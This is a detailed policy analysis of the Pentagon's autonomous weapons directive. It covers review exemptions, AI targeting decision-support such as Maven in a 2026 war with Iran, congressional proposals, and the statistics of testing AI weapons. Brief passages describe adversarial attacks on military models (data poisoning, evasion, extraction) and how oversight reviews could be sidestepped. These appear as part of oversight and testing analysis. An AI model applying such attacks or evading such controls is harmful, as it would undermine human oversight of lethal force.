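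The rules for later changes are based on a weapon's operating states. A simple attack drone might have four: searching, tracking, attacking and returning. Its "state transition matrix" is a table showing which states can follow each state. After a software change, testers must identify any new states and confirm that critical safety features still work. DOT&E can order extra testing of each new or revised state, and a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. For example, an update might let the drone go back to searching when it loses its target, instead of returning home as it did before. This changes the matrix, and the drone may then attack something nobody intended it to attack.

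This scheme suits conventional software better than a retrained neural network. A new recognition model can leave all four states and every transition unchanged and still start mistaking ambulances for troop carriers. Testers are also supposed to look for "other relevant changes", which would include this one, but they would need to rerun recognition tests to find it. Allen warned in 2022 that the process could become impossible to get through if each retraining required another senior review. He suggested that reviewers approve the retraining and testing method in advance and list the new features that would require another review. The 2023 text is looser than his proposal and requires a new review only when the system differs substantially from what officials approved.

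The department wrote the rules on changes for the period "after" a weapon's initial operational test, but a middle-tier or software programme may not include that test. Without it, the service still has to monitor for changes that need more testing, but it is less clear when the detailed rules on operating states begin to apply.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the new version was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). That is true of the structure, since the 2012 text already had the definitions, the human-judgment standard, two senior reviews and a waiver. Some details became stricter and others looser.

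Several requirements became stricter. In 2012 the Department of Defense told reviewers to check that a weapon would finish its engagements within the intended time, and in 2023 it added the geographic area and other limits. It also added findings on risks to non-targets, monitoring after fielding, rapid reprogramming and the AI principles, and an explicit rule that a substantially modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review. The total number of items on both lists rose from 11 to 14.

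Other changes gave programmes more room:

- The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new, and so is the one for defensive weapons that are networked with a base but stand somewhere else.
- The 2012 waiver could not remove the legal review from the senior-review requirements. The 2023 waiver has no such exception, though the services' separate duty to conduct legal reviews remains.
- Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform had to be designed so that it would not pick new targets if it lost communications. The 2023 text has no equivalent sentence and relies on the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.
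- In 2012 every new operating state had to undergo testing. In 2023 this became "appropriate and tailored" testing as directed by DOT&E.

Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, thought the exemption for uncrewed vehicles could apply broadly. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, he imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for self-defence. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without a senior review, provided it did not target humans, even though the tanks would have crews inside. Kallenborn's reading is generous, because the exemption still requires a supervising operator. But the directive does not define "defending", and a drone deep in enemy territory is under threat from almost everything around it.

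Human Rights Watch objected to a change in the directive's wording on testing. The 2012 version required testing measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version required them only to provide "sufficient confidence". The newer phrase is weaker but closer to what testing can deliver, since no set of trials can guarantee how a weapon will behave in every battle. However, nobody has said how much confidence is sufficient. Human Rights Watch also objected to the removal of references to "control". A Pentagon official told the group that the change was for technical accuracy and that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment.

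Supporters and critics largely agreed that the new directive made the review process clearer. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that under the old directive it wasn't clear whom to approach or how to start a review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the added procedure was meant as a green light, because a project manager could now see what criteria to satisfy.

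### Four hard cases

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but when too many missiles arrive at once, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode in which it picks and shoots targets itself. In that mode it is an autonomous weapon, but it is exempt from senior review because an operator supervises it, it defends a crewed ship and it fires at materiel. The exemption depends partly on how the gun is used. If the Navy wanted to mount the same gun on land and let it fire automatically at approaching infantry, three senior officials would have to approve because the targets would be people.

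Exempt weapons can still fail badly. The Patriot air-defence system also has an automatic mode, and Patriot launchers fired in error in 2003, according to Breaking Defense. Under the directive, the safety of exempt weapons depends on the testing section and the operator's ability to intervene. The 2023 exemption for networked defences weakens that ability when an enemy jams the link to a distant supervisor.

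A weapon like the Israeli Harpy, by contrast, would need both reviews if the United States were to develop and field it. The Harpy circles over an area for up to nine hours, waits for emissions that match its library of enemy radars, then dives onto the source. Its operator chooses a region and a kind of target but no particular radar, and a kind of target is not a specific target group. No exemption applies, because the Harpy attacks with lethal force and isn't defending a base or vehicle. It would need the reviews even though the underlying technology dates from around 1990 and needs no machine learning. A shorter-range missile fired at one known radar, with its seeker switched on only when that radar should be the sole emitter in view, could count as semi-autonomous. The two weapons might use very similar seekers, but the Harpy searches for longer and over a wider area.

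A drone that finishes its dive after losing its radio link is usually semi-autonomous. Earlier versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep pursuing a selected target without a connection, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026. The operator had already picked the target, and homing in on it is one of the functions that semi-autonomous weapons may perform alone. If the drone then loses sight of the target, it stays semi-autonomous as long as it aborts or crashes harmlessly. Designing it to look for another vehicle instead makes it an autonomous weapon, though the change may take only a few lines of software.

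In the last case, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The operator clearly selected a specific target group at launch, since the directive gives a particular tank formation as an example. Just Security argues that it is unclear whether the swarm may then search the area for tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The definition doesn't specify how long a group lasts or how far apart its members may move.

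The need for senior review probably depends on whether the sensors have followed each tank since the operator chose the group. If they have, the drones are still attacking what the operator selected. If the swarm must search for tanks and estimate which ones came from the formation, it is selecting targets by type, as the Harpy does. An enemy formation under attack is likely to scatter, so a programme office that plans to let the swarm keep searching ought to seek senior review. An office that preferred to avoid the review could plausibly argue from the directive's wording that the swarm is intended only for specific target groups.

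### Has any weapon been through the review?

A department spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Three years later, a decade after the directive was issued, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022).

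The answers then became vaguer. At a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023, a Pentagon official said that staff were "constantly having conversations" about how weapons fell under the directive, but that he could not comment on individual systems. That October the department again refused to discuss the review process for any particular weapon and gave no explicit reason (Vincent, 2023). In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. Congress now requires a yearly report that lists the weapons approved, refused, waived and under review (DefenseScoop, 2024), so its committees should know more than the public.

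Ten years passed without a review, possibly because the process frightened people off. Allen called it "incredibly rigorous" and saw the fact that no organisation had even tried it as perhaps the strongest proof. Horowitz describes the review as a simple checklist of things any weapon should satisfy anyway, and blames myths about the directive for holding developers back. These views can be reconciled, because each item on the list is ordinary, but assembling the evidence for all of them and getting three very senior signatures is a lot of work, particularly for an officer who believes the answer must be no. The examples of Pelini and Murray show that people did misunderstand the directive, but no public case has come to light of a specific weapon being abandoned as a result.

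There may also have been little to review. Ship and base defences were exempt, and more ambitious projects, such as the Air Force's drone wingmen and the Navy's uncrewed ships, were still experimental in early 2023. Small drones that operate entirely on their own have been slow to arrive even in wartime. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the platform itself, though they think Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. Their definition is stricter than the directive's, which requires only that a weapon select and engage targets on its own, as the Harpy could decades ago.

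Finally, programmes may stay outside the review by design. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Just Security concluded that a potentially autonomous weapon was being run as a semi-autonomous one by choice. No public evidence shows that the motive was to avoid the review, and commanders may simply want a person to decide. If so, the directive creates the right incentive, because it exempts programmes in which a human chooses each target from two rounds of approval.

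The risk comes from the capability that remains in the software. If jamming cut a unit's radio links, the unit would have a strong reason to let such drones choose targets themselves. The directive forbids commanders to do this without specific approval. But that approval, or a waiver, would have to come in the middle of a war, for a mode that testers may have examined much less closely than the one the unit normally uses.

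For the years up to 2022, the shortage of eligible weapons and the confusion about the rules explain fairly well why no reviews are on record. Neither explanation assumes that anyone evaded the process, though the 2019 statement leaves room for waivers, since a weapon with a waiver has not "been required" to undergo review either. Since 2022 the department has been silent, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies. The written justifications for exemptions would help most, because they would show how many programmes came close to needing review and what reasons they gave for not needing it.

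## Which military AI falls outside the directive?

Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, and much of the AI that helps armed forces decide whom to attack does not count as one. The Department of Defense lists seven exclusions:

- Cyber capabilities are exempt, so an AI agent that breaks into enemy networks needs no review under the directive, whatever damage it does.
- Unarmed platforms are exempt, including a surveillance drone that finds targets for other weapons.
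- Mines are exempt, even though a mine attacks whatever sets it off and nobody picks the victim.
- Unexploded ordnance is exempt.
- Unguided munitions are exempt, such as ordinary artillery shells.
- Munitions that an operator steers by hand are exempt, for instance those guided by wire or laser.
- Any autonomous or semi-autonomous system that is not a weapon system is exempt.

The exclusions for shells, hand-guided missiles and unexploded ordnance matter little here, because none of them uses software to choose a target. The largest gap is the exemption for systems that are not weapons, which covers decision-support systems that find, rank or recommend targets while a person makes the formal decision.

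The directive can cover one copy of a program and not another. If a recognition model on an armed drone points out possible targets to the operator, it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the directive's testing duties apply. If the model runs on a server at headquarters and sends the same operator the same list, the directive does not require testing. The law of war, the department's AI principles, the cybersecurity authorisation and any tests the purchasing pathway requires still apply. But these requirements can be much less demanding than the directive's, as the example of the snow-covered farm machinery showed.

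### When the human has seconds

A weapon's classification under the directive depends on the last human choice before the attack. Suppose a program proposes 50 buildings as targets and an officer approves them one by one. The officer has selected all 50, even if the program did all the analysis. The classification is the same whether the officer spent an hour on each building with fresh satellite images or eight seconds looking at a dot on a map.

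For weapons the directive covers, the department sets some conditions that make human approval more meaningful. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, the relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources, and commanders must learn the system's limits. None of these conditions applies to decision-support software, although an officer who relies on it to identify a building may need them more than a drone pilot who is looking at the target.

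Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She testified that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She doubted that a person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm.

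A quick approval can be harmless if other people have already checked the target carefully. In conventional strike planning, many planners with different expertise check each other, as Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute pointed out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. An AI planner may consider the same factors, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to see how it reached its answer. If software replaces most of those planners, the officer who gives final approval may be the only person to examine the target.

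The Pentagon answers that people remain in charge. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official says the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that responsibility for any AI tool rests with its operator and the chain of command. The official also attributes the human-in-the-loop rule to Directive 3000.09, but the directive contains no such rule. Making the operator responsible establishes who is accountable for a mistake, but it doesn't give the operator more time or information.

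### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. The system came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). Users plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Senior officials said Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

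O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds. Individual targets could have received more attention than that, because many teams work in parallel and some sites had been in military databases for years. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence and make sure they were hitting legitimate military targets.

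Press accounts differ on how large a role Anthropic's language model Claude played in choosing targets inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Both accounts could describe the same list. Under the directive's logic, an entry becomes a target when a person accepts it, so Maven was outside the directive on either account as long as somebody approved each strike.

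Air defence crews have only seconds to respond because a missile is coming at them. Planners attacking fixed buildings usually have more choice about the pace, although an opening strike loses some of its value if the enemy has time to disperse. The shortage of time to check such targets therefore results partly from commanders' decisions, which rules could affect.

In March 2026, during the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a "program of record", according to CSIS. That status did not make it a weapon system under the directive.

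### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, a girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other death tolls range from 156 to more than 170.

There is strong evidence that American missiles hit the school. Munitions experts found that photographed fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use it, according to a legal analysis in Just Security. Several news organisations have reported that a preliminary military inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible. The government has not formally accepted blame. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, and finally said he would accept the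 Pentagon's findings, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

The best-supported explanation is that the military was using an old description of the site. Air Force Times, citing an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, reported that the school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to the same report. Separate entrances had appeared by early 2016, and Google Earth showed an outdoor play area by 2017 (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). The school also had its own website. Yet US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used target coordinates from outdated data, according to two people cited by WRTV on the preliminary inquiry. The error came from target coding by the Defense Intelligence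 Agency, according to the legal analysis in Just Security.

A government intelligence analyst apparently flagged the change in 2019, but the note went unseen because the relevant systems did not communicate with each other, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. Specialists can also look for changes by comparing new satellite images with old ones, but military experts told Semafor that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

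Accounts conflict on whether AI contributed to the mistake. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it and that it was probably a common human error. Semafor's sources also blamed people. By late November, O'Connor was summarising media reports that listed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings as causes. The officials spoke early in the inquiry, and no public documents support either account.

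More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target. The answer is not publicly known, and neither is whether Maven ranked the site, whether Claude processed its record, or how long anyone looked at it before approving the strike. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that the investigation had been with a military command for months while leaders held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence. The Pentagon had still not released the investigation's findings in late November.

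The outdated record is enough to explain the strike without any AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. But software that turns database entries into strike plans within minutes can also carry an old mistake through to an attack, with fewer people to question it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. This may have happened at Minab, though no public evidence shows that it did.

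Directive 3000.09 would probably not have prevented the strike. The missiles seem to have gone where people aimed them, so better testing of the Tomahawk would have made no difference. If the directive had covered Maven and required a senior review, one item on the second review's list would have been relevant. The reviewers must verify that somebody is monitoring changes in "data inputs" that could contribute to failures. Good monitoring might have exposed target records that nobody had updated for a decade, but it might equally have missed them, since the analyst's warning was in another system.

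Lewis suggested that militaries ask for features in AI tools that would prevent civilian harm. They rarely do, he said, "so they don't get them". A purchasing office could require targeting software to show the age of each record and to warn the user when newer images exist. Testers could then load outdated entries into the software and count how many it flagged.

### Proposals to change the scope

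Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want the department to count software as an autonomous weapon if it commands munitions and can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They argue that the existing definition already depends on what people do rather than what the weapon is made of. If a headquarters program assigns targets to hundreds of drones and orders them to attack, the program makes the lethal decision and each drone carries out an instruction. The current directive arguably covers the program and drones together, since it lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack only what an operator has selected and defines an operator as a person. But a programme office that assessed each drone separately could miss this, and the proposed wording would make it explicit.

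The objection is that this definition would still leave out Maven as officials say they use it, because a person approves the targets. Bondar and Mande say more broadly that their change would make the directive cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or destruction. Read literally, that includes software that sorts intelligence reports or schedules tanker aircraft. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could not review all such software twice, especially if its algorithms change every few weeks.

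Just Security published a more cautious proposal in July 2026. It would keep the definitions and have the department explain how they apply to new cases, starting with how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be. The directive partly answers this already by ruling out general classes of targets. A fuller explanation would help determine how the definitions apply to the swarm that arrives after its target tanks have scattered. Under the proposal, the department would also explain where AI agents fit if they plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders.

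Clarifying the directive is the easiest change to make, and it would help programme offices that want to follow the rules. But a clearer definition of a target group only matters for systems that the directive covers. If the department explained that planning agents are not weapon systems, the directive would still not cover them. American officials have also deliberately kept some of the directive's terms flexible. An exact limit on distance or time that suits a tank formation might make little sense for ships.

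The House Armed Services Committee's version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 addresses decision-support software most directly. It would order the Pentagon to revise the directive to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The text, as quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, names operational planning, target development, engagement recommendations and "weaponeering" (choosing the right weapon for a target). The revised directive would cover Maven even if a person approved every strike. Clark called the proposed revision a "big change".

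Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, thinks that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". But he also worries that controls could constrain AI unnecessarily, and that officials would be slow to loosen them as the technology improved. Unnecessary constraints could harm civilians as well as the armed forces, because a well-designed tool might catch an outdated record that tired analysts would miss. The provision's wording is also very broad, since even a weather forecast can materially influence a decision to attack. Congress would require guidelines without saying how strict they must be, so the Pentagon could comply with a few pages of general principles. The provision takes effect only if it is kept in the final act.

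The Senate's version would instead forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS noted that the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve, so it would put a vague phrase from the directive into law.

The House wording covers the gap best, if the Pentagon does not require the full senior review for every planning tool. Software that recommends targets could instead come under the lighter duties that already apply to semi-autonomous weapons. The services would then have to produce evidence of how often the software is wrong, but three senior officials would not have to approve each version. None of the four proposals sets out this arrangement, which would still depend on the services to test their own software honestly.

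### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump gave the Pentagon an opportunity to settle these questions when he signed NSPM-11 on 5 June. The memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating the directive fell on 3 September. It also requires a yearly review "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems", according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The directive's two main versions were more than ten years apart. Annual reviews could keep the rules up to date, but they also give officials a yearly chance to remove safeguards they find inconvenient.

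Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) feared that a hurried revision would cut testing and lead to attacks on friendly troops or on civilians in countries that host American forces. The United States could lose its bases or overflight rights there after such an incident, he argued, which gives adversaries a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing one. Two of his six questions explicitly covered decision-support systems. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire that resulted from their recommendations, and who would deal with the civilian harm they might cause. He wanted answers by 26 June. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS spoke to Gallego about a week after he sent the letter.

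Michael Horowitz, whose office wrote the 2023 version, was less worried. He told NOTUS that his team had drafted the text to adapt to new technologies, and that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. He did see a role for Congress in requiring by law that a human make the decision to use force.

Horowitz's trust seems most justified for weapons that could hurt their users. Soldiers don't want a drone that may attack their own vehicles, and they will complain if they get one. They have less incentive to demand reliability from software that recommends distant targets, because its errors may kill civilians in another country and its users may never find out. Lewis considers the failure to check results afterwards a bigger risk than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. The handling of the Minab investigation suggests that such checking can be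 slow even after a very public disaster.

No revised directive was publicly known by early December, three months after the deadline. Oliverio's report on the September hearing, published 13 days after the deadline, still cited the 2023 text as the department's policy. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without publishing it, although it released both earlier versions. With no new text available, there is no public sign of whether the drafters mean to include decision-support software.

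The department is already building the organisation that will depend on the new rules, before those rules are in place. Vincent reported that, according to a memo of 30 November, the planned Autonomous Warfare Command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. If the annual reviews go ahead, a weapon developed for that command could pass its first senior review under one version of the directive and face its second under another.

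## How is military AI tested, and what can a test show?

The officials who apply the revised directive will rely on test results, whatever it ends up covering. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a drone may see little more than a few percentages, which can be much weaker evidence than they seem. AI software learns its behaviour from examples, so testers can't find its mistakes by reading its rules. They have to try it out, then judge how far the results would hold in a war.

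### The manual for AI testers

Operational testers work from the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which DOT&E issued for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual also covers live-fire testing, which measures how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does. It was still in force in July 2026, when the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* page listed it with no amendments. Developmental testers have two Department of Defense guidebooks, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and its companion, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025). Such guidance is generally optional for programmes, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

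The manual applies on every acquisition pathway. For the small attack drone that recognises vehicles, the programme's main test document would have to include:

- a "model card", which describes what the recognition model is for, how well it performs in various conditions and where its limits are;
- a "data card", which explains where the data came from and how people collected and labelled it;
- performance measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, plus others suited to the mission;
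- the process for building and maintaining the test data;
- a strategy for evaluating the operator and the machine together;
- a strategy for assessing the safety of functions that depend on AI;
- any simulations, and how testers will check that they are realistic;
- a monitoring plan for changes in the design or the environment that may call for more testing.

In the detailed plan for each test, testers must also identify conditions that could push the drone outside its expected limits and give priority to test cases under those conditions. They must record when and how often engineers retrain the model, including during the test, and which data is real and which is synthetic.

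There is no minimum score or number of trials. Testers decide what makes a test adequate, and the manual gives examples of how they might do so. They could measure how much the test data differs from the training data, or check whether combinations of features that occur in the field also occur in the test. A test set with plenty of snow and plenty of tractors would fail the second check if it had no tractors in snow.

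DOT&E reviews exceptions to these procedures for programmes on its oversight list. The services themselves apply the manual to most other systems, including many cheap drones and prototypes.

### The data that testers can demand

Department of Defense rules divide data into four sets. Developers train the model with a training set and adjust it with a validation set. Both developers and testers receive a third set, called the test set, so that they can measure the finished model in the same way. Only the testers see the fourth, the independent test set. It must share no items with the other sets, represent real operations, and contain both familiar and unfamiliar examples.

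Keeping test pictures secret matters because a model can score well on pictures it has seen before without having learned to recognise tanks. Developers who never train on a shared test set can still inflate their scores on it by trying many versions of a model and keeping whichever scores best. A supplier's brochure may quote the score on the shared set, but a buyer should give more weight to the score from an independent test on secret pictures.

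The programme manager must ensure that testers get the training data, the information describing that data and the model's technical specifications. Testers can also ask for the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model), the training settings and access to the developer's computing environment. These go into the contract, but testers only advise on what it includes. If the manager signs without buying this access, the supplier may be entitled to refuse it.

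### How many successful trials are enough?

Suppose each trial is one attack run, and the drone succeeds if it hits the right vehicle and no others. A drone with reliability R has a probability of Rⁿ of succeeding in all n trials. To show with 95% confidence that a drone's reliability is at least R, testers need enough trials that a drone with reliability R would pass them all no more than 5% of the time. This means Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(R).

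| Reliability to demonstrate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if the plan allows one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Each additional nine in the reliability standard multiplies the number of trials required by about ten. If every trial used up a $20,000 drone, demonstrating 0.999 reliability would cost about $60 million in drones alone. Good weapons can also fail small tests. A drone that works 95% of the time exceeds the 0.90 standard, but it has only a 23% chance of completing 29 trials without a failure.

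The 95% confidence figure means that a drone below the standard would rarely have passed this test, provided several assumptions hold. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the drone is reliable.

The trials have to be independent. Three hundred frames from ten seconds of video of one parked tank do not count as 300 trials, because a model that recognises the tank in one frame will probably recognise it in the next. If testers make 30 passes over each of ten vehicles, and the outcome depends entirely on the vehicle, the 300 passes provide only as much evidence as ten trials. Ten successes in ten trials support a claim of only at least about 0.74 reliability at 95% confidence. Real cases fall between this extreme and full independence, so a test report should give the number of different vehicles, days and places as well as the number of runs.

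The trials also have to represent the missions. A recogniser that is right 98% of the time in clear weather and 60% in snow will score about 96% on a range where 5% of the trials have snow. Even if that result is reported honestly, the same software will score about 71% in a winter campaign where 70% of the missions have snow.

The drone in the field must be the same as the one tested. Retraining produces a different model, so the earlier 299 successes are evidence about a model the army no longer uses. They are still some evidence about the new one, since two versions that share most of their data will often behave alike, but the formula doesn't account for that. The manual warns that even repeated training on the same data can produce different models. It also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit a smaller computer, a change that a supplier might not think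 of as a new version.

Testers must decide in advance what counts as a failure and when to stop testing. If a supplier submits 20 versions, each with a true reliability of 0.90, there is about a 62% chance that at least one will complete 29 trials without a failure. An official who sees only that version's report will think the standard has been met. A record of every attempt would prevent this mistake.

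The formula assumes that failures occur at random with a fixed probability, but an enemy who discovers that a certain camouflage net fools the drone will use that net everywhere. The drone's reliability could then fall from 0.999 on the test range to almost zero within weeks.

Testers can reduce the number of live flights in two ways. The manual lets them draw on the contractor's results, earlier government tests and simulation, if those sources are sound. They can also pick the test conditions systematically, which the manual calls combinatorial testing. With five factors, such as weather, light, terrain, vehicle type and camouflage, and four settings of each, there are 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen trials can cover every pair of settings. This is a very good way to find faults, but it doesn't estimate how often the drone will fail in war, because the testers chose the conditions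 to be varied rather than typical.

### False alarms when targets are rare

Even an accuracy figure from a fair and representative test can mislead if targets are scarce. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of real targets (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of everything else (its specificity). A surveillance drone passes over 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. The classifier flags 95 of those, but it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 false alarms. Of the 590 alarms, only 95, or about 16%, are real targets.

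On a test range where half of the objects are targets, 95% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. Ranges often have many more targets than the countryside does, because testers have little reason to pay for a day of flying over empty fields.

Of the manual's three standard measures, only precision changes between the two places. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and it drops from 95% to 16%. Accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, is 95% in both places, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Accuracy is the least useful of the three for rare targets, because a program that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate over those 10,000 objects. A precision figure is useful only if the report also states how common targets were in the test.

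Improving the classifier's sensitivity hardly helps. Even if it caught every real target, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. Raising its specificity to 99% instead would make 49% of its alarms correct, and raising it to 99.9% would make about 91% correct. A buyer writing requirements for this kind of software should therefore probably focus mainly on reducing false alarms.

A human check reduces the number of false alarms but may not eliminate them. Suppose an operator approves all 95 real targets and rejects nine out of ten false alarms. About 50 false alarms still get through, so about a third of the approved list is wrong. An operator with only a few seconds and the same blurry picture that the software misclassified would probably reject fewer.

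### Testing the operator and the enemy's tricks

Testers need to measure the operator and the software together. The manual requires them to assess how often the system does something unintended, how quickly it responds and whether users can predict and interpret its behaviour, including when it leaves its normal range of performance. They must also assess whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. The methods can include cognitive and physiological measurements of the operators.

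The manual leaves the design of such trials to the testers. For software that recommends targets, they could plant known errors in its list, have officers review the list at the pace of a real campaign, and count how many errors they catch. A second group could do the same job without the software for comparison. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* cites MIT research that found surprising gaps between people alone, AI alone and the two together. A model's score when tested alone may therefore be a poor guide to how well people will perform with it.

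The live-fire rules require testers to include data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data behind the model, and evasion, in which the enemy alters what the model sees. Testers must also include interrogation, which means querying the system to learn about it, and extraction, which means getting information out of it. Courtney's finding that no rule makes adversarial testing a formal stage for AI models therefore needs some qualification. However, this requirement applies to the live-fire testing of combat systems, which a model bought as ordinary software may never go through.

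An attack test can prove that the drone has a weakness, for example if the testers fool it with a painted tarpaulin. If they fail to fool it, they have shown only that one team didn't find a weakness with the time and budget it had. No formula like the one for reliability converts that result into a probability.

### Simulation, stages and later checks

Nobody can fly 2,995 attack runs for every version of a cheap drone, so testers combine live trials with other methods.

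| Method | What it does well | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs thousands of cases, including rare and dangerous ones | Live trials with real sensors, weather and crews |
| Staged testing | Limits the damage from an early fault | A test of the whole mission under its hardest conditions |
| Monitoring after fielding | Picks up conditions that nobody tested | Testing before use, since the first failure may kill someone |
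| Regression tests | Show whether an update broke something that worked before | New tests for new functions, places and enemies |

Success in simulation may not carry over to real flight. A well-known example is an AI dogfighting program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research. The software easily beat a human pilot in a digital simulator, and DARPA then put it into a real aircraft with a test pilot on board who could switch it off. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) said that many of the new manoeuvres that had excited people in simulation led the pilots to end the test.

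The program's managers were less concerned. One of them, Hefron, said "We didn't run into any major issues" in I-Connect007's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, though the live results differed from the simulated ones, as he had expected. Both accounts can be true. The software may have flown much as designed while the pilots, who could not tell a clever manoeuvre from a fault, reasonably stopped it. The simulator did not model the pilots' unease, so an engineer could have improved its model of the air and still missed this problem.

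A simulation also tests only the problems its designers thought to include. If they never thought of snow-covered tractors, a million runs won't include one. The manual requires testers to check simulations against reality before relying on them. It suggests using them for "infrequent and dangerous conditions", but those conditions have the least real data to check against.

Staged testing deals with this by moving gradually towards combat conditions. The drone's software might be tested on recorded video, in a simulator, in flights with no warhead, and in live attacks on a range, then issued to one unit before the rest of the army gets it. A fault found at an early stage is cheap to fix. The weak point is the decision to move on, because each stage is easier than the next and a good result makes people want to skip one.

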